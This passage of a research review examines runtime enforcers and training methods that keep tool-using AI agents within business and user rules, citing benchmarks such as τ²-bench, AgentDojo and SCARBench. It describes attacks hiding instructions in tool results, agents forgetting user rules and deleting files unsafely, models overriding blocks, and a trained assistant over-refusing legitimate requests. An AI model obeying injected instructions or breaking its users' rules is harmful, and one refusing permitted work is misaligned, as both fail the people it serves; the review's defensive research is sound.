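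The same graph can enforce a procedure. In a test with a coding assistant, FORGE blocked the command that publishes code until security scans had run after the latest edits and covered all of them. A rule that only required an earlier scan would have let the agent scan the code, edit it and publish the unscanned version.

Palumbo and colleagues translated τ²-bench's customer service policies for airlines and retail into Datalog. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview four times on each of 164 tasks. The prompt included the written policy whether or not FORGE was on. With FORGE on, the models' average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

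FORGE blocked a call in 33 of the 150 combinations of an airline task and a model. Success rose by 31 percentage points in those 33 and hardly changed in the other 117, so the gain seems to come from the blocks. A model that rarely proposes a forbidden call therefore has little to gain from an enforcer in normal use, although the enforcer still protects against the rare mistake.

### What blocking costs

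An enforcer can make agents safer but also block much legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of tool calls. They used a GPT-4o agent that saw the user's request again after each batch of results. Adding FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks without attacks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which forbids consequential actions once the agent has seen untrusted content, cut completion to 33.2% with almost no further gain in security. A developer might reasonably prefer a much simpler defense, which limits the agent to tools that a model selects based on the user's request. It let 3.1% of attacks succeed but kept completion at 73.4%.

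FORGE's graph contributes to the problem because it is conservative by design. It marks each model message as dependent on everything earlier in the conversation, whether or not the model used it. One untrusted document can therefore taint everything the agent does afterwards, unless the policy includes a way to identify actions the user requested.

In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured the tradeoff between blocking forbidden calls and completing tasks. They applied five increasingly strict sets of rules to recorded sequences of tool calls, with errors and forbidden calls mixed in. Under the strictest set, the enforcer stopped 68.1% of the forbidden calls and wrongly blocked 6.7% of the harmless ones, and task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. Checking only the format of arguments stopped none of the forbidden calls. The experiment used a script that replayed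 fixed calls, not a language model that could read the reason for a block and try something else, so the fall in success is probably much steeper than it would be for a real agent.

False blocks can also come from rules that look for suspicious text. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested a filter for known attack patterns, which is a simpler job than checking a procedure. The filter stopped all 48 attacks in their collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries whose "or" conditions resembled a common attack.

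Delay depends more on what happens after a block than on the check itself. The AEGIS filter adds about 8 milliseconds per call, and FORGE reaches a decision in less than one millisecond. Tasks on τ²-bench took less than 7% longer under FORGE. In a medical research system that must get approval before it queries a drug database, FORGE prevented all 40 of the unapproved queries that the agents had made without it, and every final answer was still correct. Mean running time rose from 59 to 67 seconds because blocked agents had to request approval and try again. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with the unguarded agent.

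### A second model as the reviewer

A second language model can read the policy and judge each call, which avoids translating the policy into code. This reviewer can handle vague rules that no program could test, but it can also be wrong about clear ones.

In tests by Kamath and colleagues, DynaGuard doubled the share of retail runs in which Qwen3-32B kept the rules, but the completion rate fell from 25.5% to 9.6%, probably because DynaGuard rejected many calls that the agent needed to make. It also let an agent open a customer's order and disclose the details before checking the customer's identity, although the policy requires that check first. On airline tasks with Qwen3-14B, however, the completion rate rose from 14.7% to 24.0%. The version of DynaGuard tested had only 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Qwen3-32B, so a stronger reviewer might do much better.

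An agent can also review its own calls. Zwerdling and colleagues had their airline agent reconsider each action against the full policy. It raised 786 alerts in 220 runs, compared with 217 from the guard code, but the alerts were only advisory, and the agent did little better than with no review.

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict for the same input, so a developer who finds an error can fix it for good. However, the check is only as reliable as the facts it receives. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on a customer's stated reason for canceling, which the software has to extract from the conversation. If it extracts the wrong reason, the check can give the wrong verdict even though it applies the rule correctly.

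### Rules forgotten over long conversations

So far the rules have come from a company, but users also set rules during a conversation, and an agent may have lost track of them by the time they matter. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARBench, which tests for this in 103 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and file management. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The next 84 messages are about the literature of Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture, and then the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file.

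Each scenario has four versions. After the rule is first stated, the conversation is either short or long (about 6,000 tokens), and the user either repeats the rule at the end or does not. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the conversation was long and the rule was not repeated, compared with about 1% in each of the other three versions. The researchers define a GHOST event as a pair of matching runs in which the model completes the task safely when the rule is repeated but unsafely when it is not. The rate of these events ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models. The tests involved no attacks on the agent, and an agent that works all day would build up a longer history than 6,000 tokens.

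Shen and colleagues also calculate that if the agent has at least a probability ε of breaking the rule at each opportunity, whatever has happened before, the probability of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this lower bound is 63% after 100 opportunities. If the minimum risk varies between opportunities, a violation is certain in the long run when the lower bounds add up to infinity. If the risk shrinks fast enough, for example by halving each time, the agent may never break the rule.

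Their defense, STAR-Guard, reminds the agent of the user's rules and checks its tool calls against them. A language model reads each user message as it arrives and stores any lasting rule it finds, along with a version that a program can check. When a later request matches a stored rule, STAR-Guard adds the rule's text to that request. A deterministic auditor then inspects each proposed call. If the agent tries to delete a file without a required backup, the auditor makes the backup, verifies it and lets the deletion proceed. If the user has prohibited the action outright, the auditor blocks it.

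STAR-Guard raised GPT-5.5's safe completion rate from 76.3% to 94.0% and eliminated unsafe completions in that test. The researchers also tested its two parts separately on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the long conversations without repetition. They compared these with a general instruction to remember earlier requirements and with DeCRIM, a method in which a stronger model criticizes the agent's proposed calls.

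| Defense | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Criticism by a second model (DeCRIM) | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| STAR-Guard, reminder only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| STAR-Guard, audit only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| STAR-Guard, both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Reminding the agent of the specific rule works almost as well as auditing its calls, while a general reminder does very little. Finding the relevant rule seems to be the hard part, and the critic also had to find it in the conversation. Auditing raised safe completion because the auditor could supply the missing step. This works well in SCARBench, where each scenario has one required step before one risky action. If the missing step were a manager's approval, the auditor could not supply it and would have to stop the task.

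### New tasks need new rules

An enforcer can check an unseen task only once it has rules for that task, so whether enforcement transfers depends on how easily someone can produce correct rules.

A missing rule is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because customers complain when they are blocked, but a missing rule leaves no sign until the agent does something the rule would have prevented. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore care more about finding every relevant passage (recall) than about avoiding irrelevant ones (precision), which an expert can delete. Longer documents make relevant passages harder to find. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies after the airline policy, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. It fell only to 0.71 when the retail policies came first. A real company manual covers many procedures, so the lower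 scores are probably closer to what a developer should expect.

Kamath and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text. An agent on Qwen3-8B reached 100% compliance and 42.1% completion with both the generated and the handwritten rules, although the generated rules contained some redundant checks. This test covered one policy from a well-known public benchmark, which Sonnet may have encountered in training. Palumbo and colleagues also use a language model to translate policies, but they recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text before anyone relies on the result. Datalog also makes it possible to search for contradictions between rules. None of this helps if the original policy is ambiguous or incomplete.

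STAR-Guard provides the best evidence that an enforcer can handle new tasks without an expert, because it writes its rules during the conversation from what the user says. With Qwen3.5-4B, failures remained in two of the 103 scenarios in each of five repetitions. This constant number suggests that the software got the rule wrong in particular scenarios, rather than the agent making random mistakes. The rules are simple, though, and it is unclear whether the method would work for a policy with many exceptions.

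Sometimes an organization has no written policy to translate into rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general-purpose guard and improves it using occasional user reports of its mistakes. A language model turns each report into a broader rule, such as one that permits sharing public information even for people in confidential jobs. When similar cases have received opposite verdicts, LiSA adds narrower rules to distinguish them. It leaves the guard's underlying model unchanged and puts the relevant rules in the prompt, where the model uses them to decide whether to allow an action.

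One mistaken report could become a general rule, so LiSA counts how many later cases have supported (s) and contradicted (c) each broad rule. It models the rule's unknown true accuracy with the probability distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) and uses a low percentile of that distribution as its confidence in the rule. At the 5th percentile, a rule with no contradictions gets a confidence of only 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.87 after 20. The guard uses a rule only if this confidence exceeds a threshold, which a developer can set higher for rules that permit actions than for rules that forbid them.

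In simulated deployments, LiSA outperformed other ways of giving a guard a memory, and it remained effective when 20% of the reports were wrong. The tests covered privacy and harmful requests, so they do not show whether users' reports could teach a guard the correct order of steps in a procedure. A model also has to interpret LiSA's plain-language rules, so it could make the same errors as other reviewer models. LiSA updates only the guard's memory, so the agent may keep proposing the same bad calls, and a shop that switched the guard off would lose everything the guard had learned.

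## An experiment with blocking on seven models

Most of the tests above start from a policy written for people, so a poor result can come from a bad translation of that policy as easily as from the enforcement. In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez avoided this problem by having a program generate both the tasks and the rules. They ran seven untrained open-weight models on these tasks without enforcement and with two forms of it.

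### Arithmetic tasks

The benchmark has 12 templates, each a procedure built from loops, branches or lists. Its eight tools are small integer functions, most with uninformative names such as tool_a, so a model cannot guess the procedure from the names. In one task, the agent calls tool_a_list and gets 8, 2 and 46. It has to send even numbers to tool_b and odd ones to tool_c, then add up the results with tool_d. All three numbers are even and tool_b returns 11 for each, so the right answer is 33. In another task, the agent keeps calling tool_a and adding the results to a total until the total reaches 10, with odd results counting double. The first call returns 2 and the second returns 5, so the agent should stop after two calls with a total of 12.

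Five difficulty levels lengthen the tasks without changing the procedure. At the highest level, the list has seven numbers instead of three, and the loop's target is 200 instead of 10. Correct runs take 2 to 50 calls, and the agent may make at most 10d + 10 calls at difficulty d. Each model made 360 runs in each setting, six for every combination of template and difficulty. With only two random seeds, those runs cover at most 120 distinct tasks. An answer counts as accurate only if the integer is exactly right.

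The rules come from a correct run of each task, so they specify the exact number of calls. A shop would not have this information, because nobody knows how many times the loop has to run until someone has run it. The design therefore favors enforcement, at least compared with a policy written before the case begins.

### Two kinds of blocking

In the baseline setting, nothing interferes with the agent, and the researchers score the trace afterwards.

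Under block-and-warn, the enforcer refuses a call that breaks a rule and returns a warning. If the agent's next call uses the same tool and arguments, the enforcer treats it as a deliberate override and allows it. Any other call that breaks a rule gets another warning, and warnings never end the run. This is not strict enforcement, because a refund agent warned for trying to pay an unverified customer could still pay by immediately repeating the call.

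Under soft-block, repeating the call does not help. The agent gets an error message and can correct itself, but the enforcer ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Despite its name, soft-block is the harsher setting. Elkoussy and Perez also define a hard stop, which ends the run at the first violation, but did not test it on its own.

The two settings differ in both the override and the forced stop, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. A setting with neither would have been useful, since many enforcers simply keep refusing.

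### Compliance rose more than accuracy

| Model | Compliance: baseline | Compliance: block-and-warn | Compliance: soft-block | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: block-and-warn | Accuracy: soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 0.508 | 0.911 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
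| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 0.556 | 0.786 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.944 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.767 | 0.597 |
| **Mean** | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.524 |

Block-and-warn raised mean compliance by 0.09. Some of that gain is expected because the enforcer and the compliance score use the same set of rules. Accuracy, a more independent measure, rose by only 0.02 on average. It rose sharply for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell for the other five models, by 0.10 on average. The losses for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-Next are small enough to be due to chance, but those for Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not.

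Elkoussy and Perez write that block-and-warn "helps most models on both compliance and accuracy". In their results, compliance rose in five of the seven models, but only two models improved on both measures. Elkoussy and Perez also say that enforcement disturbed two of the strongest models, which were already close to their compliance ceiling. This fits the two Qwen models, whose compliance fell slightly, but does not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost the most accuracy while its compliance rose.

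The results for each layer of rules help explain this. The table gives the share of rules satisfied, averaged over the seven models, and the number of blocks.

| Layer | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Blocks under block-and-warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, branching | 90.2% | 84.7% | 61.3% | 1,213 |
| L2, arguments from the prompt | 94.7% | 89.5% | 78.0% | 61,111 |
| L3, overall sequence | 34.8% | 72.9% | 62.7% | 62,811 |
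| L4, pairwise order | 48.1% | 85.5% | 71.1% | 0 |
| L5, call counts | 91.9% | 89.8% | 85.9% | 10,088 |
| L6, exact arguments | 90.2% | 79.1% | 67.9% | 0 |

Block-and-warn made models much better at following the order of steps and somewhat worse at everything else. Overall compliance still rose because the two ordering layers have a large weight in the score.

Models often got the right answer despite calling tools in the wrong order. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied only 15% of the L3 rules but got 94% of the answers right. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often batch together calls that the procedure lists one after another. Batching usually makes no difference with these tools. For example, three calls to tool_b return the same numbers whether the agent makes them together or in turn. At the shop, however, an agent that requested an identity check and a refund together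 could pay an impostor. The benchmark penalizes harmless and harmful batching equally, so it probably overstates both the harm from misordered calls and the benefit of preventing them with the enforcer.

A compliant trace can also lead to a wrong answer. On a template where the agent must pick out certain list items for extra processing, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5% for compliance but 6.7% for accuracy.

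### Models that give way

Models seldom overrode a block by repeating the call. They did so after about 2% of blocks overall, with rates of 4.1% for prompt arguments and 1.1% for the overall sequence. Elkoussy and Perez say that a model "listened" if it abandoned the call after the warning, which doesn't mean it made a better call instead. Gemma-4-26B accounts for about 96,000 of the roughly 124,000 blocks in L2 and L3, or about 270 per run, although the budget never exceeds 60 calls. Either blocked attempts did not count toward the budget or one attempt could set off several blocks. The model's accuracy did not improve with these corrections.

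Anand and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent that is blocked without being told a compliant next step keeps trying blocked calls and never finishes its task.

Giving way to a block is also harmful when the block is a mistake. Qwen3.5 satisfied every L2 rule and 99.6% of L6 rules without enforcement, so its arguments hardly needed correcting. Under block-and-warn, these figures fell to 92.7% and 83.1%. The enforcer probably blocked some calls that were right, or at least harmless, and the model changed them when it should have overridden the block. The override exists for such cases, but to use it, a model has to rely on its own judgment instead of the warning.

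Block-and-warn also made most runs longer, by about six calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for Gemma-4-26B. Some of the extra calls are repairs. Others are steps the model would have skipped, because the warnings led it to continue when it would otherwise have stopped. This seems to be why block-and-warn helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which missed a quarter of the L2 rules without enforcement. On three templates with loops, its accuracy rose by 25 to 30 percentage points. The benefit shrank as tasks got longer. At the lowest difficulty, its accuracy was 84.7% with block-and-warn and 62.5% without enforcement; at the highest, it was 70.8% and 56.9%. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the steeper decline under block-and-warn to more frequent warnings on harder tasks.

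These results are not evidence of lasting learning. The models' weights did not change, and a low rate of insistence means only that a model reacts to a warning it has just read. The researchers never retested a model after a period of enforcement, so the experiment does not show whether it would avoid the mistake in its next task with the enforcer switched off.

### Three violations and out

Soft-block lowered accuracy in all seven models. It also gave the lowest compliance of the three settings in three models, although the paper reports four.

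Forcing a run to stop does damage because it prevents the agent from repairing mistakes, and many mistakes can be repaired. An agent that has made the right calls in a poor order can still reach the right answer if the run continues. If the run is stopped, the steps the agent never reached also count against it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash satisfied 65% of branching rules without enforcement and 21% under soft-block, probably because many runs ended before they reached the branch. Long tasks are especially likely to be stopped if a single rule covers the whole sequence, since three mistakes anywhere in 50 calls would end the run.

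Elkoussy and Perez use the gap between a model's accuracy under block-and-warn and under soft-block to measure how many mistakes it can correct when given the chance. Gemma-4-31B is very correctable by this measure, with 91% accuracy under block-and-warn and 50% under soft-block. Kamath and colleagues raised GPT-5's task success from 61.0% to 64.3% with Agent-C, which replaces a bad call instead of ending the run.

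Qwen3.5 is an exception. It did better under soft-block than under block-and-warn on both measures, and its compliance of 0.937 was its best in any setting. The limit should have little effect on a model that rarely breaks the same rule three times. It is less clear why Qwen3.5 did better than under the milder setting. The experiment did not include a block with neither an override nor a limit, which might have helped explain the result.

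### Blocks that the definitions do not predict

The block counts do not match the rules as Elkoussy and Perez define them. Under their definitions, L2 and L3 rules have no bad prefixes, yet these two layers account for 92% of the blocks. L4 rules have bad prefixes, and models broke about half of these rules without enforcement, but L4 produced no blocks.

The paper says only that no run triggered the L4 checks, which restates the count. Its published algorithm suggests a fuller explanation. The enforcer checks the rules one by one and responds to the first violation it finds. If it reaches the L3 rules first, it records an out-of-order call under L3 and never gets to L4. This can happen only if some L3 rules have bad prefixes, contrary to the definition of L3. One such rule, that tool_b comes before tool_d, appears under L3 in a sample of the checker's output.

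The 61,111 blocks for arguments remain unexplained. The software may treat a requirement the agent has not yet met as a violation, at least when the agent tries to give its final answer. This is a guess, but it would fit the observation that block-and-warn keeps models working for longer. The code would show whether it is right. Elkoussy and Perez say they have released the code, but no public copy is easy to find, and in late July 2026 the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, linked to no model, dataset or demo.

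If the software blocked calls whose faults the agent could still have repaired, some of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary blocks, and a more careful enforcer might avoid that part of the loss.

Anand and colleagues' MENTOR is designed to be more careful in this way. It treats a task as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result. Each position records which requirements remain. MENTOR works out in advance which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would help meet a remaining requirement. It blocks calls of the first kind. If a call does neither, MENTOR lets it run but suggests a more useful one. An agent that began an L3 sequence in the wrong place would therefore get advice instead of a block, unless a rule on call counts prevented it from starting again.

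### Stopping halfway through a transaction

Stopping a run does no harm in this benchmark, because the tools only do arithmetic, but it could do a lot of harm at the shop. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer, pays the $80 and then calls log_case with the wrong order number three times. Soft-block would end the run with the money paid and no record of it, and the next agent to handle the case might pay again. Elkoussy and Perez say that the choice between blocking, warning, rolling back and handing over to a person depends on the use, and that their two settings are too simple to cover it.

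Rolling back means returning a system to its earlier state. Databases do this with transactions, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions, and the software discards or repairs the parts that fail. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) argue that common harnesses treat an action as settled as soon as the tool returns, so a fault partway through leaves partial effects behind. Their system waits to settle a transaction until it has a complete record of what the transaction read and changed, and until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This improved recovery in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

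These methods work best on data that the harness controls. For actions that reach the outside world, *Cordon* (2026) describes an outbox that holds irreversible effects until the software can validate the whole task. A confirmation email could wait there, but the refund could not if the log entry needs the refund's reference number.

After the payment, the shop can only compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, a database technique that divides a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. It criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the right operation, since the model may make one up. Even the right operation can leave the shop worse off than if it had never acted. To reverse a refund, the shop would have to charge the customer again, and the charge might fail or the customer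 might dispute it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back actions.

Reversing the refund in the example would be the wrong response anyway, because the customer was genuine and the amount was correct. Only the log entry is missing, and an employee who received the trace could write it in a minute. Escalation to a person suits cases like this, where the remaining problem is small but the software has no rule for it. The harness also has to hold back the task's other actions while the employee decides. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that pausing or canceling a run does not always do this, so another payment could go out while the employee is still reading the trace.

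## Experiments that train for compliance and test on unseen procedures

Besides blocking calls, Elkoussy and Perez trained an eighth model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the compliance score as half of its reward. They tested it with no enforcer running, which estimates T0 − U0, the effect of training alone.

### Scoring each attempt

The training set has 300 short tasks built from 15 templates. Each prompt states a procedure that takes three to seven calls to a set of four arithmetic tools. Most tasks also include an unrelated call at the beginning, the end or both, so that memorizing a fixed sequence does not work. Training used GRPO, which compared the model's 16 attempts at each task, and changed only a rank-8 LoRA adapter. It took about 317 hours on one NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop computer.

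The reward for an attempt is

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 D

C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. D measures how close the trace is to that of the correct reference run. To calculate D, the software finds the edits with the smallest total weight that turn one trace into the other. Adding, removing or replacing a call has a weight of 1, and changing only a call's arguments has a weight of 0.5. If the total weight is d, then D = exp(−d).

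In the paper's example, the reference trace is tool_a(x = 1) followed by tool_b(y = 2). The model calls tool_a(x = 9), then tool_c(z = 0), then tool_b(y = 2). The wrong argument adds 0.5 to d, the extra call adds 1, and the last call matches and adds nothing, so d = 1.5 and D = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.223. The distance term adds 0.056 to the reward, compared with 0.25 for a perfect match.

This term penalizes some traces that break no rule. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer and then looks up the order, while the reference trace puts the lookup first. Both traces obey all four of the shop's rules, but d is 2, so D falls to 0.135 and the agent loses about 0.22 of its reward. In the benchmark, the compliance rules also come from the reference run, so three quarters of the reward depends on resembling that run.

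### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Elkoussy and Perez tested the model on four sets of short tasks and on the longer tasks in the full benchmark from their enforcement study. The last three rows of the table group the full benchmark's tasks by how similar they are to the training tasks.

| Test set | Tasks | Compliance: before | Compliance: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Mean calls: before | Mean calls: after |
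|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Trained patterns, extra calls | 100 | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Trained patterns, unseen tool names | 39 | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| **Full benchmark** | 360 | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 50.5 | 9.1 |
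| Longer versions of trained patterns | 120 | 0.616 | 0.878 | 30.0% | 73.3% | 36.5 | 8.4 |
| New combinations of trained elements | 210 | 0.525 | 0.724 | 4.2% | 49.5% | 64.0 | 10.0 |
| No counterpart in training | 30 | 0.606 | 0.724 | 13.3% | 46.7% | 10.5 | 4.9 |

Both measures rose on every test set. Some tasks used the same arithmetic functions under unseen names, such as cross_reference and aggregate_metrics, and the trained model did almost as well on them as on tasks with familiar names. This is good evidence that the model did not just memorize tool names.

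The gains from training are much larger than the average gains from blocking, but the blocking experiment used seven other models, most of which started from a much higher score. Nobody has run Qwen3-4B with the enforcer on, so it is unclear which method would help it more.

### How much of the gain is procedural skill

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the model acquired a transferable procedural skill. Each prompt states the procedure, so this skill would be following written instructions.

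On tasks without a counterpart in training, right answers rose from 4 to 14 out of 30. The paper calls this result its strongest evidence, but all 30 tasks come from a single template. In them, the agent explores a network from a starting point, asking for each point's neighbors and their values, with two tools that never appeared in training. If the tasks used the same two random seeds as the blocking experiment, only about ten of the 30 are distinct. The set of unseen patterns is also small, with two templates, one with a loop that stops at a target and one with a series of branches. Right answers on this set rose from 3 to 18 out of 39. Training included other procedures with branches and one with a short fixed loop, so the model had already practiced both branches and loops.

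The low starting point raises another doubt, because a model that gets 4.8% of answers right on tasks of three to seven calls may be failing at something more basic than procedure. On the full benchmark, the untrained model made about 50 calls per task, and Elkoussy and Perez say it cycled through tools without progress. Learning when to stop and how to format an answer would raise accuracy on every test set, including the unfamiliar ones. Stopping sooner cannot explain much of the gain on the short tasks, because the number of calls hardly changed there. Better formatting could explain part of the accuracy gain on those tasks, but probably not the rise in compliance from 0.628 to 0.803 on unseen patterns. The compliance score depends on the calls, not the final answer.

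The skill is also fragile. Adding one or two unrelated calls to a familiar task reduced the trained model's accuracy from 67.5% to 46.0%, even though its training had included such additions. The model barely improved on several of the longer training templates. On one that filters a list before processing it, accuracy rose only from 0% to 5.6%, and compliance fell from 0.707 to 0.505.

Results were worst on nested loops, in which one loop runs inside another. Accuracy stayed at 0% on the benchmark's template that combines nested loops with branching. On a short template with a fixed two-by-two loop, accuracy fell from 85.7% (six of seven tasks) to 14.3% (one of seven), even though this template was in the training set. Elkoussy and Perez say that the untrained model's success meant little, because it made very few calls and happened to satisfy permissive rules. This is hard to reconcile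 with the scores. The untrained model had a compliance score of 0.956, and under the paper's definitions, skipping the inner loop would violate the heavily weighted rules on sequence and call counts. It also gave the exact integer six times. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do these tasks and training made it worse at them, though seven tasks are too few to be sure.

The experiment does not show that the compliance score caused the improvement, because Elkoussy and Perez did not train a comparison model on correct answers alone or one that imitated the 300 reference traces. Either might have done as well. All three parts of the reward rose together during training, so the model probably was not gaming one of them.

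### A reward that multiplies

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, did test the parts of a reward separately. ToolRLA is a training method for an assistant that helps financial advisors look up portfolios, funds and market data. The assistant must not guarantee returns or recommend individual stocks. Its model, Qwen3-14B, first imitated 4,200 traces and then went through GRPO with eight attempts per query. The reward adds four scores:

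- **Format** is 1 if the output is well formed and 0 if not.
- **Correctness** is the product of three numbers from 0 to 1: whether every tool name is real, the share of required tools called, and the accuracy of the arguments.
- **Efficiency** is 1 if the run is as short as the best known run, and it falls in proportion to the number of extra steps.
- **Compliance** is −10 if the run breaks a regulatory rule and 0 if not.

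Multiplying the three numbers prevents the model from making up for a low score on one with high scores on the others. If the refund agent invented a tool but got everything else right, its correctness score would be 0, whereas an average would give it 0.67. However, the share of required tools called does not depend on their order. An agent that paid the refund before verifying the customer could still get a full correctness score, so this reward measures only part of procedural compliance.

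Liu compared versions of the training on 500 queries from the service.

| Training | Tool error rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 40% |
| Imitation only | 38% | 68% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with the full reward | 15% | 88% |
| The same, without the efficiency score | 17% | 85% |
| The same, without the compliance penalty | 15% | 87% |
| The same, with correctness terms added instead of multiplied | 22% | 80% |
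| Full reward, then preference training | 14% | 91% |

Multiplying the correctness terms made the biggest difference of any reward design choice. When Liu added them instead, the detailed reward did no better than a simple success-or-failure reward, which gave a 21% error rate and 82% completion.

The compliance penalty seems to have had less effect. With the simple reward, 6.5% of responses violated a regulatory rule. With the added terms and the same −10 penalty, the rate was 6.2%. It fell to 0.8% only in the complete system, which combines multiplied terms with a final stage of preference training. In that stage, compliance officers chose one response from each pair, and training made responses like the ones they chose more likely. Liu does not give the violation rate for the multiplied reward before this stage, but attributes most of the improvement to the officers' choices.

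The officers could recognize violations that the automatic checker missed. When an advisor asked whether a client had made large withdrawals, the GRPO-trained model reported one of $500,000 and added that the client might be losing confidence in the market. The checker found no forbidden phrase, but the remark was an unsupported guess. After preference training, the model reported only the withdrawal. The checker flagged fewer than 3% of attempts after 1,000 steps of GRPO, so the model had little left to learn from the checker. Preference training at first made the assistant refuse 8% of legitimate requests, but this fell to 1.5% after Liu added about 300 pairs in which the helpful answer was preferred.

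A larger penalty would probably not have helped, because GRPO measures each reward against the others in its group. Suppose three attempts score 3, four score 2 and one breaks a rule. If that last attempt is otherwise perfect, a penalty of 10 gives it a score of 3 − 10 = −7 and a training weight of −2.62. Penalties of 5 and 20 would give almost the same weight, −2.52 and −2.64. This fits Liu's finding that 20 was no better than 10, but it does not explain why 5 was too small. The penalty of 10 also gives the four attempts that scored 2 a weight of +0.24, so training encourages them. If the eighth attempt had scored 2 instead of breaking a rule, their weight would have been −0.77.

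### Three months with financial advisors

More than 80 advisors used the trained assistant for over 1,200 queries a day. Over three months, the share of queries they had to retry by hand fell from 28% to 9%, the share they abandoned fell from 35% to 14%, and the average consultation fell from 12 minutes to 7. Such evidence from real use is rare, but it does not isolate the effect of training, because Liu also replaced the earlier system's design, a chain of separate models for classifying requests and choosing tools. The paper's summary also lists a fall in violations from 12% to 0.8% as a deployment result, although the same two figures appear in its results on the 500 test queries.

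The deployed assistant combines training with a runtime check. Before running a tool, the software checks that the tool's name exists and, if it does not, returns an error listing the valid tools. Invented tool names fell from about 8% to less than 1% with the combination of this check, reinforcement learning and practice at recovering from the error. Liu does not report how often the model would invent a tool with the check switched off.

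The 500 queries came from the same service as the training data, so they are a weak test of how the model handles unseen procedures. On two public benchmarks of tool use, the trained model scored 51.3% and 71.8%, ahead of GPT-4's 46.2% and 67.1%. But Liu does not give scores for Qwen3-14B before training, so these results do not show that the training transferred.

### Learning one policy by heart

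The alternative is to train a model on a single policy until it no longer needs the text. A group led by a different Liu studied how well this works as policies become more complicated. Their program, CC-Gen, generates artificial policies with a chosen number of tasks and a chosen depth of nested conditions. At depth 1, a rule has one condition, such as "if the order is over $500, get approval". At depth 3, conditions are nested three levels deep. A task counts as a success only if every action is right.

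The baseline trains a model to imitate up to 30,000 correct traces that include written reasoning. The proposed method, CAP-CPT, adds an earlier stage of training. A language model sorts the policy's statements into facts, general behavior, simple conditions and complex conditions, then writes exercises for each type. It turns facts into paraphrases and questions, and conditions into thousands of invented cases to work through. For example, the model being trained might calculate the baggage fee for a silver member in economy class with three bags.

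The table shows success rates for policies with five tasks after training on 30,000 traces. The trained models no longer see the policy.

| Depth | Qwen2.5-32B: policy in prompt | Qwen2.5-32B: imitation | Qwen2.5-32B: CAP-CPT and imitation | Qwen3-32B: policy in prompt | Qwen3-32B: imitation | Qwen3-32B: CAP-CPT and imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% | 82% | 78% | 80% |
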